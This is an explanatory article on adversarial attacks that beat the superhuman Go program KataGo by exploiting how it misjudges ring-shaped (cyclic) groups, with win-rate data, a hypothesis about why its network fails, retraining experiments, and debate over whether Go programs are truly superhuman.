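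This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs a full search for KataGo at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's visits per move, so they used it only in some tests.

The adversary's network starts with random weights and has six blocks, compared with the victim's 40. At first it would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn very little. The researchers therefore started it against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the final network when that network played without search, they gradually increased the network's search visits, up to 131,072 per move, and raised the required win rate to 75%.

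### The first attack: an early pass

The first successful adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, places a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo appears to be far ahead, so it passes too, and two passes in a row end the game.

Two people would agree at this point that the adversary's scattered stones are dead, and KataGo would win easily. But the matches used computer rules, which remove such stones only if they could not survive even if KataGo passed every turn. These stones could, so they stay on the board. An empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to nobody, so KataGo gets no points for most of its empty territory, while the adversary gets points for its whole corner.

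This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, but one more pass would make it lose by about 86. A little search mostly stops the attack. Even when the adversary used the more compute-intensive version of its own search, its win rate fell from 88% when KataGo had 8 visits to 8% when it had 16.

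Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted whether this was a real weakness, since it disappears under human scoring. I think it was a real mistake, because KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as input, these rules were the most common in its training, and the researchers had switched off the options that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. But the mistake is weak evidence about whether KataGo understands life and death, because a strong human would also call the scattered stones dead. KataGo failed to account for what the rules require before dead stones are scored as dead.

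Wang and colleagues then patched the victim so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves were all inside its own completely secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 of its test games against the patched victim. But the patch weakens the victim in a kind of position called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo checkpoint, learned to beat the patched victim by setting up such positions, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

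The main adversary, trained from scratch against the patched victim, learned differently. At about 220 million training steps, it was winning by attacking large groups that were running out of liberties, with many single stones and kos around them to complicate the position. Only some of these groups were cyclic. By about 270 million steps it was mostly attacking cyclic groups, and towards 500 million it began to win consistently against opponents that used a lot of search.

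### A game with a ring

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, analysed a typical game in which the patched victim played Black with 1,600 visits per move and a slightly earlier version of the final adversary played White with 600.

White's opening is poor. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human player would also be happy with Black's position.

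At move 20, White begins to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which are dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo is more likely to leave a move unanswered where it is already strong.

The four stones become useful at move 74, when White starts to surround Black's stones in the top left. The encirclement takes more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, those black stones connect in a ring around White's small group, so there are white stones both inside and outside the ring.

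KataGo, playing Black, has its last chance to save the ring at move 189. Several simple moves would save it, and Black would then win by a huge margin. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

White needs Black's cooperation to get this far, since only Black can complete a black ring. The adversary gets it in nearly every game, even though such groups are very rare in normal play. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a discussion of KataGo's weakness, estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason.

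### What a beginner sees

The diagram illustrates the danger with a small constructed position on part of a larger board. X is Black and O is White. White's outer stones belong to a living group, and White also holds the points just beyond the gaps at A4 and G4.

```
     A  B  C  D  E  F  G
1    O  O  O  O  O  O  O
2    O  X  X  X  X  X  O
3    O  X  O  O  O  X  O
4    .  X  O  .  O  X  .
5    O  X  O  O  .  X  O
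6    O  X  X  X  X  X  O
7    O  O  O  O  O  O  O
```

Black's ring has 16 stones and three liberties: A4, G4 and E5. White's seven inner stones have two liberties, D4 and E5. The ring has no eyes and can't connect to other black stones, so it survives only if Black captures the inner stones first.

If Black moves first, Black plays E5. The inner stones now have one liberty, D4, and White can't save them. White can play A4 to threaten the ring, but Black captures all seven stones by playing D4. This opens enough space inside the ring for two eyes, so Black's group is alive.

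If White moves first, White plays A4 from the outside. If Black replies at E5, the ring's only liberty is G4, and White captures the ring by playing there. If Black plays elsewhere, White takes G4 and captures the ring at E5 next. Black can't prevent this by playing E5 after White takes G4, because that would fill the ring's last liberty without capturing anything.

A beginner might not work out all of these lines, but can see that the ring has white stones on both sides, few liberties and no eyes. That is enough reason to look for a way to save it. The rings in the adversary's games are larger and the races last longer, but Pelrine thinks someone who had played for a few months or less might have found the rescue at move 189. Defending should also be an easy decision for a player with a big lead, since an unnecessary defensive move would lose only a few points.

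Caution may explain part of the beginner's advantage. During training, the researchers repeatedly tested the adversary against an early, much weaker KataGo checkpoint. At about 220 million steps, when the adversary was beating the strongest network without search, its win rate against the weak one began to fall. When the weak network was far ahead, it often captured loose stones or made other unnecessary defensive moves, and some of these happened to save the large group. It didn't seem to be any better at recognizing the traps. Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who often defend because they can't tell whether they have to.

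This happened before the adversary had settled on cyclic groups, so it may not explain the later games. But it means a player can avoid a trap without having the relevant concept. A player who explains why the ring is in danger, as Pelrine does, gives better evidence of understanding than one who happens to make a safe move.

### Win rates and cost

The table shows how often the final adversary won, using 600 visits per move throughout.

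| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against patched victims, but it also beat the unpatched victim, so, unlike the seki adversary, it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch.

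The last two figures are less certain than the others. With 50 games, a score of 72% is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 84%, so the two rows may not differ. The researchers also ran the 10-million-visit search in 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time. More threads tend to weaken a search with a fixed number of visits, so one with fewer threads might have defended somewhat better.

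Even so, these were extremely strong opponents. Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move, and that with 512 visits it is more than 600 rating points above the best human player, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97%. The estimates combine results from games between several programs and assume that rating differences can be added together. That assumption is reasonable for programs that play ordinary Go, but it fails for the adversary.

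Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and roughly one million games, fewer than 2% of KataGo's 57 million. The two percentages differ because many of the adversary's games were against a victim that searched heavily, so each of those games took more computation. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Since the figure for KataGo's training is a lower bound, the true shares are probably smaller.

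This attack would have been hard to write by hand. The researchers tried several simple strategies, including playing random moves near the edge of the board and mirroring the opponent's moves, but none worked well against the patched victim, even when it played without search. The attack also needs room, and on boards smaller than 12 by 12 the adversary did not build its rings or win.

### Confidence up to the capture

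For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is usually too late to save it. A player who noticed the danger 20 moves earlier would still have had time to connect the ring to safety.

KataGo's estimate doesn't always change in a single drop. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, shows the estimate throughout one game that KataGo played without a patch, using 4,096 visits per move.

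| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |
| 273 | The adversary captures the group |

The swings happened during a ko fight. In a ko, a player who wants to take back a stone must first move elsewhere, usually making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Each threat and its answer delay the capture by two moves. One likely explanation is that KataGo's search finds the capture when it is close enough, but misses it when a threat delays it further. The estimate then returns to the value head's evaluation of the ring as safe.

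If that's right, the search and the value head evaluate the group differently, and the search is correct whenever it reaches far enough ahead, so it would be hard to say that KataGo has a single belief about the group. The adversary's own estimates are less extreme and change much more slowly over the same games. A network with the same general design can therefore learn to evaluate these positions better, though the adversary trained on them in every game.

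### How much search helps

The adversary's win rates fall as KataGo searches more, but better judgment of rings is only one possible explanation. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies without search, so its predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. More search might also lead KataGo to build fewer rings for some unrelated reason.

To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on fixed positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

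They did the same with six more positions, which they chose because the adversary could capture the ring just three moves after the decisive mistake.

| Visits | First set, solved out of 10 | Short traps, solved out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo failed to solve only one of the short traps. It failed again with one million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. More search helps in positions like these, but 2.5 million visits is a lot of computation for a rescue that a novice might find.

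Five other positions were much harder. They came from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and each was again its last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with one billion visits per position, around 100 times as much search as programs typically use in computer tournaments.

These results are consistent because the positions differ in difficulty. KataGo had lost the first games with very little search, but it had lost the last five even with a million visits. Avoiding the final adversary's traps also requires looking further ahead. In samples of 25 wins each, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake when an earlier adversary played KataGo with little search, and 8.4 moves after it when the final adversary played KataGo with 10 million visits.

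A rough calculation shows why two extra moves matter so much. Suppose the capture requires four more moves by the adversary, and KataGo's policy head gives each of them a probability of 5%. Until the adversary captures the ring, the value head rates nearly every line as a win for KataGo, so the search divides its visits roughly according to the policy head's probabilities. About 0.05⁴ of the visits, or six in a million, therefore reach the capture. If the capture takes eight such moves, even a billion visits will usually miss it.

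The true probabilities vary from move to move, and a search that finds part of the plan will shift its visits towards that plan. But long ladders pose much the same problem, since there too the search depends on the policy head to guide it to the end. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so adding search is not a practical defence.

Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and searching beyond 600 didn't help. It still had trouble predicting KataGo's replies. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine. In five of those, it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. Switching from its usual search to the version that also simulates KataGo's search let it find the winning move in all five, although one position required simulating 100,000 visits for each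 of KataGo's replies.

### The adversary is a weak player

Wang and colleagues would not have called the adversary's wins an attack if it were simply better at Go than KataGo, so they also tested it against people. Tony Wang, a co-author and Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. He also beat the earlier pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games.

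For a month, the researchers also let anyone play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Kyu ranks run from around 30 for a complete beginner down to 1 for a solid club player.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the adversary, because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponent's moves in all these games. A person doesn't play like KataGo, so many of the adversary's traps would have depended on replies the person didn't make. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have made much difference, since the adversary transfers poorly even between KataGo checkpoints. Its weak openings support this view. In the annotated game, it was losing badly before move 10.

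The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a loop like rock, paper, scissors. Some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among very strong players of games like Go. Self-play gives an agent little protection against the adversary's attack, because both sides evaluate rings the same way. If neither player sees that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and the games will contain few examples of a ring being captured.

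### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues next played the adversary against two programs it had never trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%), which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), which used 80,000. With these settings, both programs beat KataGo at 128 visits more often than not, so they were probably superhuman.

A novice should win practically no games against such opponents, so even these low percentages are unexpectedly high. On the usual rating scale, a 6.1% score corresponds to a gap of about 475 points, whereas the real gap between a 17-kyu player and a superhuman program is thousands of points. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its opponents'.

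An experienced Go player commenting on the LessWrong version of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thinks the programs misjudge rings in the same way and differ mainly in how they reach them. For much of the game, the victim has many moves that are almost equally good. The adversary has memorised sequences that lead KataGo into a ring, and another program may leave those sequences by accident, without detecting the danger. On this view, the adversary's low win rates against other programs reflect how narrowly it learned the attack more than how well those programs evaluate rings.

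Human players provide a good test of this, because they can adapt when the opponent plays an unexpected move. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He follows roughly these steps:

1. Build a small group in an area where the program is likely to surround it.
2. Let the program surround it, or tempt it into doing so, until its stones form a ring.
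3. Surround the ring from outside, starting loosely and far enough away that the program doesn't respond.
4. Close in and make the capture certain before the program defends.

Throughout the game, he also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result. According to *Human games*, another page of the project's website, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone else ran and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the program still had enough points to win.

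Pelrine also beat this program after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, extra stones that one side places before the game starts. With nine, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. The handicap also made it harder for Pelrine to build his inner group, because the program already had stones around the area he wanted to use. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had several weaknesses, and the program could have lived easily or captured important white stones, but it did neither.

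Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, including in 6 of 9 games when it used 4,096 visits per move and in at least one when it used 100,000. He beat KataGo too when it used 100,000 visits per move and a newer network than the one the adversary had trained against. Other players have since used the attack against three other strong programs, ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Sai.

These wins are the best evidence that the weakness concerns a general kind of position. If the adversary had only found a few unusual sequences that worked against one network, Pelrine could have learned little from it that worked against others. His success against Leela Zero is especially strong evidence, because Leela Zero is a separately trained network.

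Pelrine's results are also clearer evidence of learning than the grandmasters' improvement on AlphaZero's chess puzzles. Even top professionals normally lose to these programs, so a general improvement in his play can't explain how Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 games out of 15.

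## Why KataGo misjudges cyclic groups, and what retraining changed

Ring attacks have beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other Go programs, so these programs probably share a fault. David Wu, KataGo's developer, also tested positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent implementation of AlphaZero's method for Go. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he reports that all three misjudge cyclic groups as badly as KataGo does, and he proposes an explanation.

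### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's hypothesis starts from the design of the network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Information about a liberty at one end of a long group has to pass from stone to stone to reach the other end. A simple way to count the liberties is to compute, for every pair of touching stones x and y in the group,

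message from x to y = (empty points next to x) + (messages to x from its other neighbours)

The count at a stone is the number of empty points next to it plus all the messages it receives. The message to y leaves out whatever came from y, so a liberty is never sent straight back to the stone it came from.

The following example is only an illustration, and nobody has found this exact procedure inside KataGo. The diagram shows a black ring of 16 stones and omits the white stones around and inside it. A plus sign marks each of the ring's three liberties.

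```
     A  B  C  D  E  F  G
2       X  X  X  X  X
3       X           X
4    +  X           X  +
5       X           X  +
6       X  X  X  X  X
```

Replacing the black stone at D6 with a white one turns the ring into a line of 15 stones without adding or removing a liberty. The table tracks the count at D2 in both versions.

| Steps | Count on the line | Count on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
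| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 32 | 3 | 12 |

Messages from all three liberties reach D2 within five steps, and the counts for the line and the ring are then both correct. No more messages arrive on the line, but those on the ring keep travelling and soon reach D2 again from the other side. By step 32, the procedure has counted every liberty on the ring four times.

To count correctly on a ring, the procedure would need to record which points it has already counted. Wu describes two possible definitions of a group's liberties. One is the number of distinct empty points next to the group. The other is a sum built up from stone to stone, as above, with a correction for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The first is mathematically more elegant, but the second is easier to compute because it needs no such record. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code that follows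 links without recording where it has been, so that it works on branching structures but fails on loops.

The two definitions give the same result for nearly every group in KataGo's training games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, and a few network layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Large rings that aren't already safe are so rare that learning the correct procedure would hardly have improved KataGo's predictions.

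Wu's evidence is that in many positions KataGo misjudges, the error disappears when he edits the position to break the ring, even if the stones still surround the group inside. It doesn't seem to matter whether the ring's liberties are mostly outside it or shared with the inner group. An objection in the forum post is that double counting can't fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replies that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success on them supports his explanation. He was more than 70% confident that it is broadly right, but had no direct proof.

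A literal miscount of liberties seems too simple an explanation. KataGo's input already marks stones with few liberties, so the network doesn't have to count them when the danger is greatest. Perhaps the network passes along a broader measure of safety, such as a group's prospects of making eyes, which outweighs the markers. Wang and colleagues also mention a position in which KataGo misjudged a ring one stone short of closing. Double counting needs a closed loop, but the network might treat a nearly closed ring as closed because it predicts the missing move.

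The edited positions fit other explanations too. Small closed loops usually contain an eye, for example, and the network might wrongly extend this to large ones. Breaking the loop would remove that error as well. A probe for liberty counts could help separate the two explanations, because only Wu's predicts that the count read from a ring will become too high in the middle layers and keep rising in later ones, with the excess appearing later for bigger rings.

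### Two boards that differ by a stone

Wang and colleagues looked for the fault inside KataGo's network by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. They changed the colour of one or two stones, or moved one stone by one point, so that the ring was closed in one version and open in the other. They chose changes that affected neither the best move nor the life or death of any group.

In one pair of positions, taken from a person's game against KataGo, the change affects the score by at most one point, but many KataGo checkpoints evaluate the two positions very differently. This is better evidence than a lost game that the ring itself causes the error, because the correct evaluation is practically the same for both positions.

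They then compared the network's activations on the two boards. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differ across the entire board.

| Pair of positions | Status of the ring | Difference in these channels |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Dead | Strong |
| From a person's game against KataGo | Dead | Strong |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | Alive | Weaker, but still clear |
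| From the same game, with the ring open in both versions | No closed ring | Nothing unusual |

The last pair is a control. Its two boards also differ by a stone, but the change neither opens nor closes a ring. The channels show nothing unusual there, so they probably respond to the ring and not just to any small change.

The same channels stand out when the position stays fixed and the network changes. Wang and colleagues compared the network their adversary had beaten with a later checkpoint trained on cyclic positions. Retraining changed these channels in much the same way as opening the ring does.

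This shows where the problem becomes visible, but probably not where it starts. In a comparison of nine checkpoints, the most recent retrained network begins to differ from the others after about layer 11, and the difference becomes pronounced between layers 16 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore say the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause. A channel that changes at all 361 points also looks more like a summary of the whole position than a count of one group's liberties. It might represent who is winning, which would change because the network misjudged the ring.

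An intervention like the ones on Leela Zero's ladder channel would give stronger evidence. Researchers could copy the channels' activations from the open ring into the network's run on the closed one and check whether the evaluation becomes more accurate. If it did, they could repeat the experiment at earlier layers to find where the error begins. They would still need to show that the network counts something more than once.

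### Failures without a ring

Cyclic groups may only be the most reliable way to exploit a broader weakness. Before the adversary settled on them, it captured large groups that mostly weren't cyclic, often after KataGo had filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected. This attack almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits, because KataGo could usually still save the group until just before the capture, and a short search was enough to find the danger. The later attacks on cyclic groups set up the capture more moves in advance.

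Wang and colleagues also constructed a position with several columns of black stones, with two empty spaces between neighbouring columns. Black wins by connecting them all, which traps a large white group. People can easily find the winning strategy. If White plays between two columns, Black immediately connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any two columns that are still separate. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

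They suspect that the task is hard because it is long, since Black loses after failing to answer even one of White's threats. If White made 20 threats, Black would lose 40% of the time with an error rate of only 2.5% per threat. A network could therefore fail this test while evaluating almost every threat correctly. Rings are different, because KataGo's value head can be confidently wrong about one for most of a game.

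A third failure, the gift attack, also involves a mistaken evaluation but no ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a new adversary trained against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. The researchers started from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet specialised in rings, to encourage it to find a different attack. The new adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. The researchers estimate that the KataGo network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

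The adversary wins by exploiting superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. Superko forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

KataGo trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. KataGo may make this mistake because similar exchanges are usually harmless in ordinary games, where superko rarely matters, so training did little to teach the network the exception. If so, the gift and ring attacks both exploit rules of thumb that fail in rare cases. More search protects KataGo much better against the gift attack than against the ring attack.

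### KataGo's own retraining

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. He selected positions from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties.

After two months, Wu reported that the network's evaluations of many cyclic positions had changed dramatically, although some kinds were harder to learn. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and it lost all 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits per move.

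Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the retrained networks, using about half as much computation as they had used to train it originally. The adversary recovered much of its success. It still captured rings, but in the example they show, the ring had moved from a corner to the middle of one side. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* later repeated the process with newer networks.

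| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | The one trained for December 2023 | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | A new one that builds larger rings | 4,096 | 75% |
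| May 2024 | A new one that builds larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

The fall from 65% to 3% came after Wu added positions from that adversary and from the gift attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to zero over 200 games. Retraining therefore works well against attacks that KataGo has already seen, but so far it hasn't prevented new ones.

The new adversary's larger, more elongated rings also work against older KataGo networks, including the one from December 2023, so this weakness was probably there all along and the earlier adversary had found a different one. That adversary had come to build almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, perhaps because many other shapes no longer worked after retraining.

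Training the new attack took fairly little computation. The researchers started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics chip). That is about 0.7% of the computation used to train the KataGo network that the new attack beat, or 9% if we include the adversary's earlier training.

Retraining probably made KataGo harder to beat, since none of these adversaries matched the original adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues had roughly estimated that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network might take 10,000 GPU-days. The later adversary used fewer than 4,000 in total to reach 75% against a stronger network, so the estimate may have been too high. The two KataGo networks have different designs, so the comparison is uncertain.

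The newest network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo had started to release stronger networks with a larger design that month, but the researchers didn't attack them, so the results don't show how well later networks handle rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to balance resistance to attacks against KataGo's strength in ordinary games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also describes a more aggressive defence. The victim, starting from the 2022 network, trained to beat the original adversary, then the adversary trained to beat the improved victim, and the process repeated for nine rounds. During the victim's training, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.

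With enough search, each victim learned to beat the latest adversary in well over 90% of games, and it usually beat the earlier ones too. But the final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the rings varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside. For a human, these differences hardly change how to defend, because the main task is still to capture the inner group before the opponent captures the ring.

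The researchers also trained new adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds provided some protection against new attacks when the victim could search more.

Before this experiment, a commenter on the forum post had predicted that, with such training, a network that couldn't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid trouble in one corner, then forget this while learning to defend another, and so on forever. The victims did have trouble applying what they had learned to new kinds of ring, but they didn't forget the old ones, perhaps because the games from all earlier rounds stayed in the training data.

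The defence also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network from which training started beat the final victim in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 rating points. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims, so many more rounds would require a lot of computation.

### A network without convolutions

If Wu is right that a convolutional network encourages double counting, a different design might avoid it. When he suggested this cause, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Each layer of a transformer can pass information directly between any two points on the board, so the network doesn't have to send a liberty count from stone to stone.

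The researchers tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, an architecture originally designed for images, and training it from scratch by self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates the new network's rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits per move, comparable to the strongest professionals. It won two of three games against professionals, losing the other after it fell behind in a complicated corner pattern that is also difficult for other Go programs. Its opponent agreed to avoid that pattern in the rematch.

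The transformer misjudges cyclic groups too. The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the transformer now used 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged cyclic positions on boards as small as 11 by 11.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that convolutions do not cause the weakness. Its result shows that a network can have the weakness without convolutions, but they may still contribute to it in KataGo, because two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. A transformer could also learn to count from stone to stone, even though its design doesn't require it.

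The transformer was also trained with less than 3% of the computation that went into the 2022 KataGo network. A larger or longer-trained transformer might do better, and the researchers leave open whether a much deeper one would solve the problem. They note that another team's hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network was more robust than a convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable. Training the adversary to attack the transformer took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer itself.

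### What is KataGo missing?

KataGo plays too well to have no concept of a living group. It also seems to represent something about rings, since the channels at layer 26 change when a ring closes, but closing a ring makes its evaluation less accurate. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes the problem as a failure to represent cyclic shapes, which may therefore not be quite right.

Participants in the forum discussion disagree about what this means for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The original poster counts the result as evidence against it, since liberties and living groups are basic concepts in a game with few concepts. One commenter thinks KataGo almost learned the natural concept and that better training might correct the remaining errors. Another thinks that almost learning it still counts against the hypothesis, because if every learner converges on natural concepts,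 KataGo shouldn't have settled on a slightly different one, especially one that lets a much weaker player win.

Wu's two definitions help explain how a near miss could happen. They almost always agree in ordinary games, so the data does very little to favor the correct one, and the network may learn whichever is easier to compute. On this account, the human concept is simple to state but harder for this kind of network to compute, so anyone defending the hypothesis would need to specify which kind of simplicity makes learners converge.

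If one faulty procedure causes all the errors, we might expect teaching KataGo about some rings to help it with the others. The repeated success of new attacks is evidence against a single cause, but it isn't conclusive, because retraining doesn't have to replace the faulty procedure. The network can also improve its predictions by learning to recognise the particular rings in its new training positions. The question in the forum post is whether KataGo has one or two bugs that training could fix or a huge number of separate errors. The attacks so far look more like separate errors, though a single faulty procedure could still cause many of them.

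After testing the transformer, the researchers identified self-play as a likely remaining cause, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. The weakness does appear in several separately trained self-play programs. But dangerous rings are rare in human games too. According to Wu, a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play. Testing a network trained only on professional games would be useful. If that network misjudged rings just as badly, the shortage of examples would probably matter more than self-play itself.

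The number of examples can't be the whole explanation either. During the nine rounds, almost a fifth of the victim's games were against an adversary that specialised in rings, yet the victim remained vulnerable to new ones. Variety may matter more, and the researchers suggest training a population of different agents, which might discover strategies like the ring attack and learn to counter them.

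A person needs far fewer examples than KataGo. Someone who knows what a liberty is can go around a ring, count each empty point once and stop when they get back to the start, even if they have never seen a ring like it. KataGo's network has no obvious way to apply the definition like this, so it has to learn a procedure that happens to work on rings.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

The forum post originally claimed that Go had been "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game counts as solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full-sized board. The new title says there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

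Some commenters still thought this was misleading, because a computer had found the attack with a large amount of computation. The post's author compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, where winning with the computer's idea would still count as beating him. A commenter replied that the case becomes borderline if the player can search for weaknesses by querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The author answered that a person can't memorise every variation, and has to learn a general idea and recognise where it applies.

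Adam Gleave, a co-author of both studies of the attacks, told Scientific American that his team now says "typically superhuman". Wu describes strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes a stricter standard called human robustness. Under this standard, an observer who knows everything about a game chooses when a person with ordinary skill takes over from the program, so the person doesn't need to predict when the program will make a mistake. The program fails if that person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. Requiring intention excludes beginners who save a ring only because they make unnecessary captures everywhere. None of the retrained networks meets even the weakest version of this standard, and neither does the transformer, because an amateur who took over in time could capture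 the stones inside the ring.
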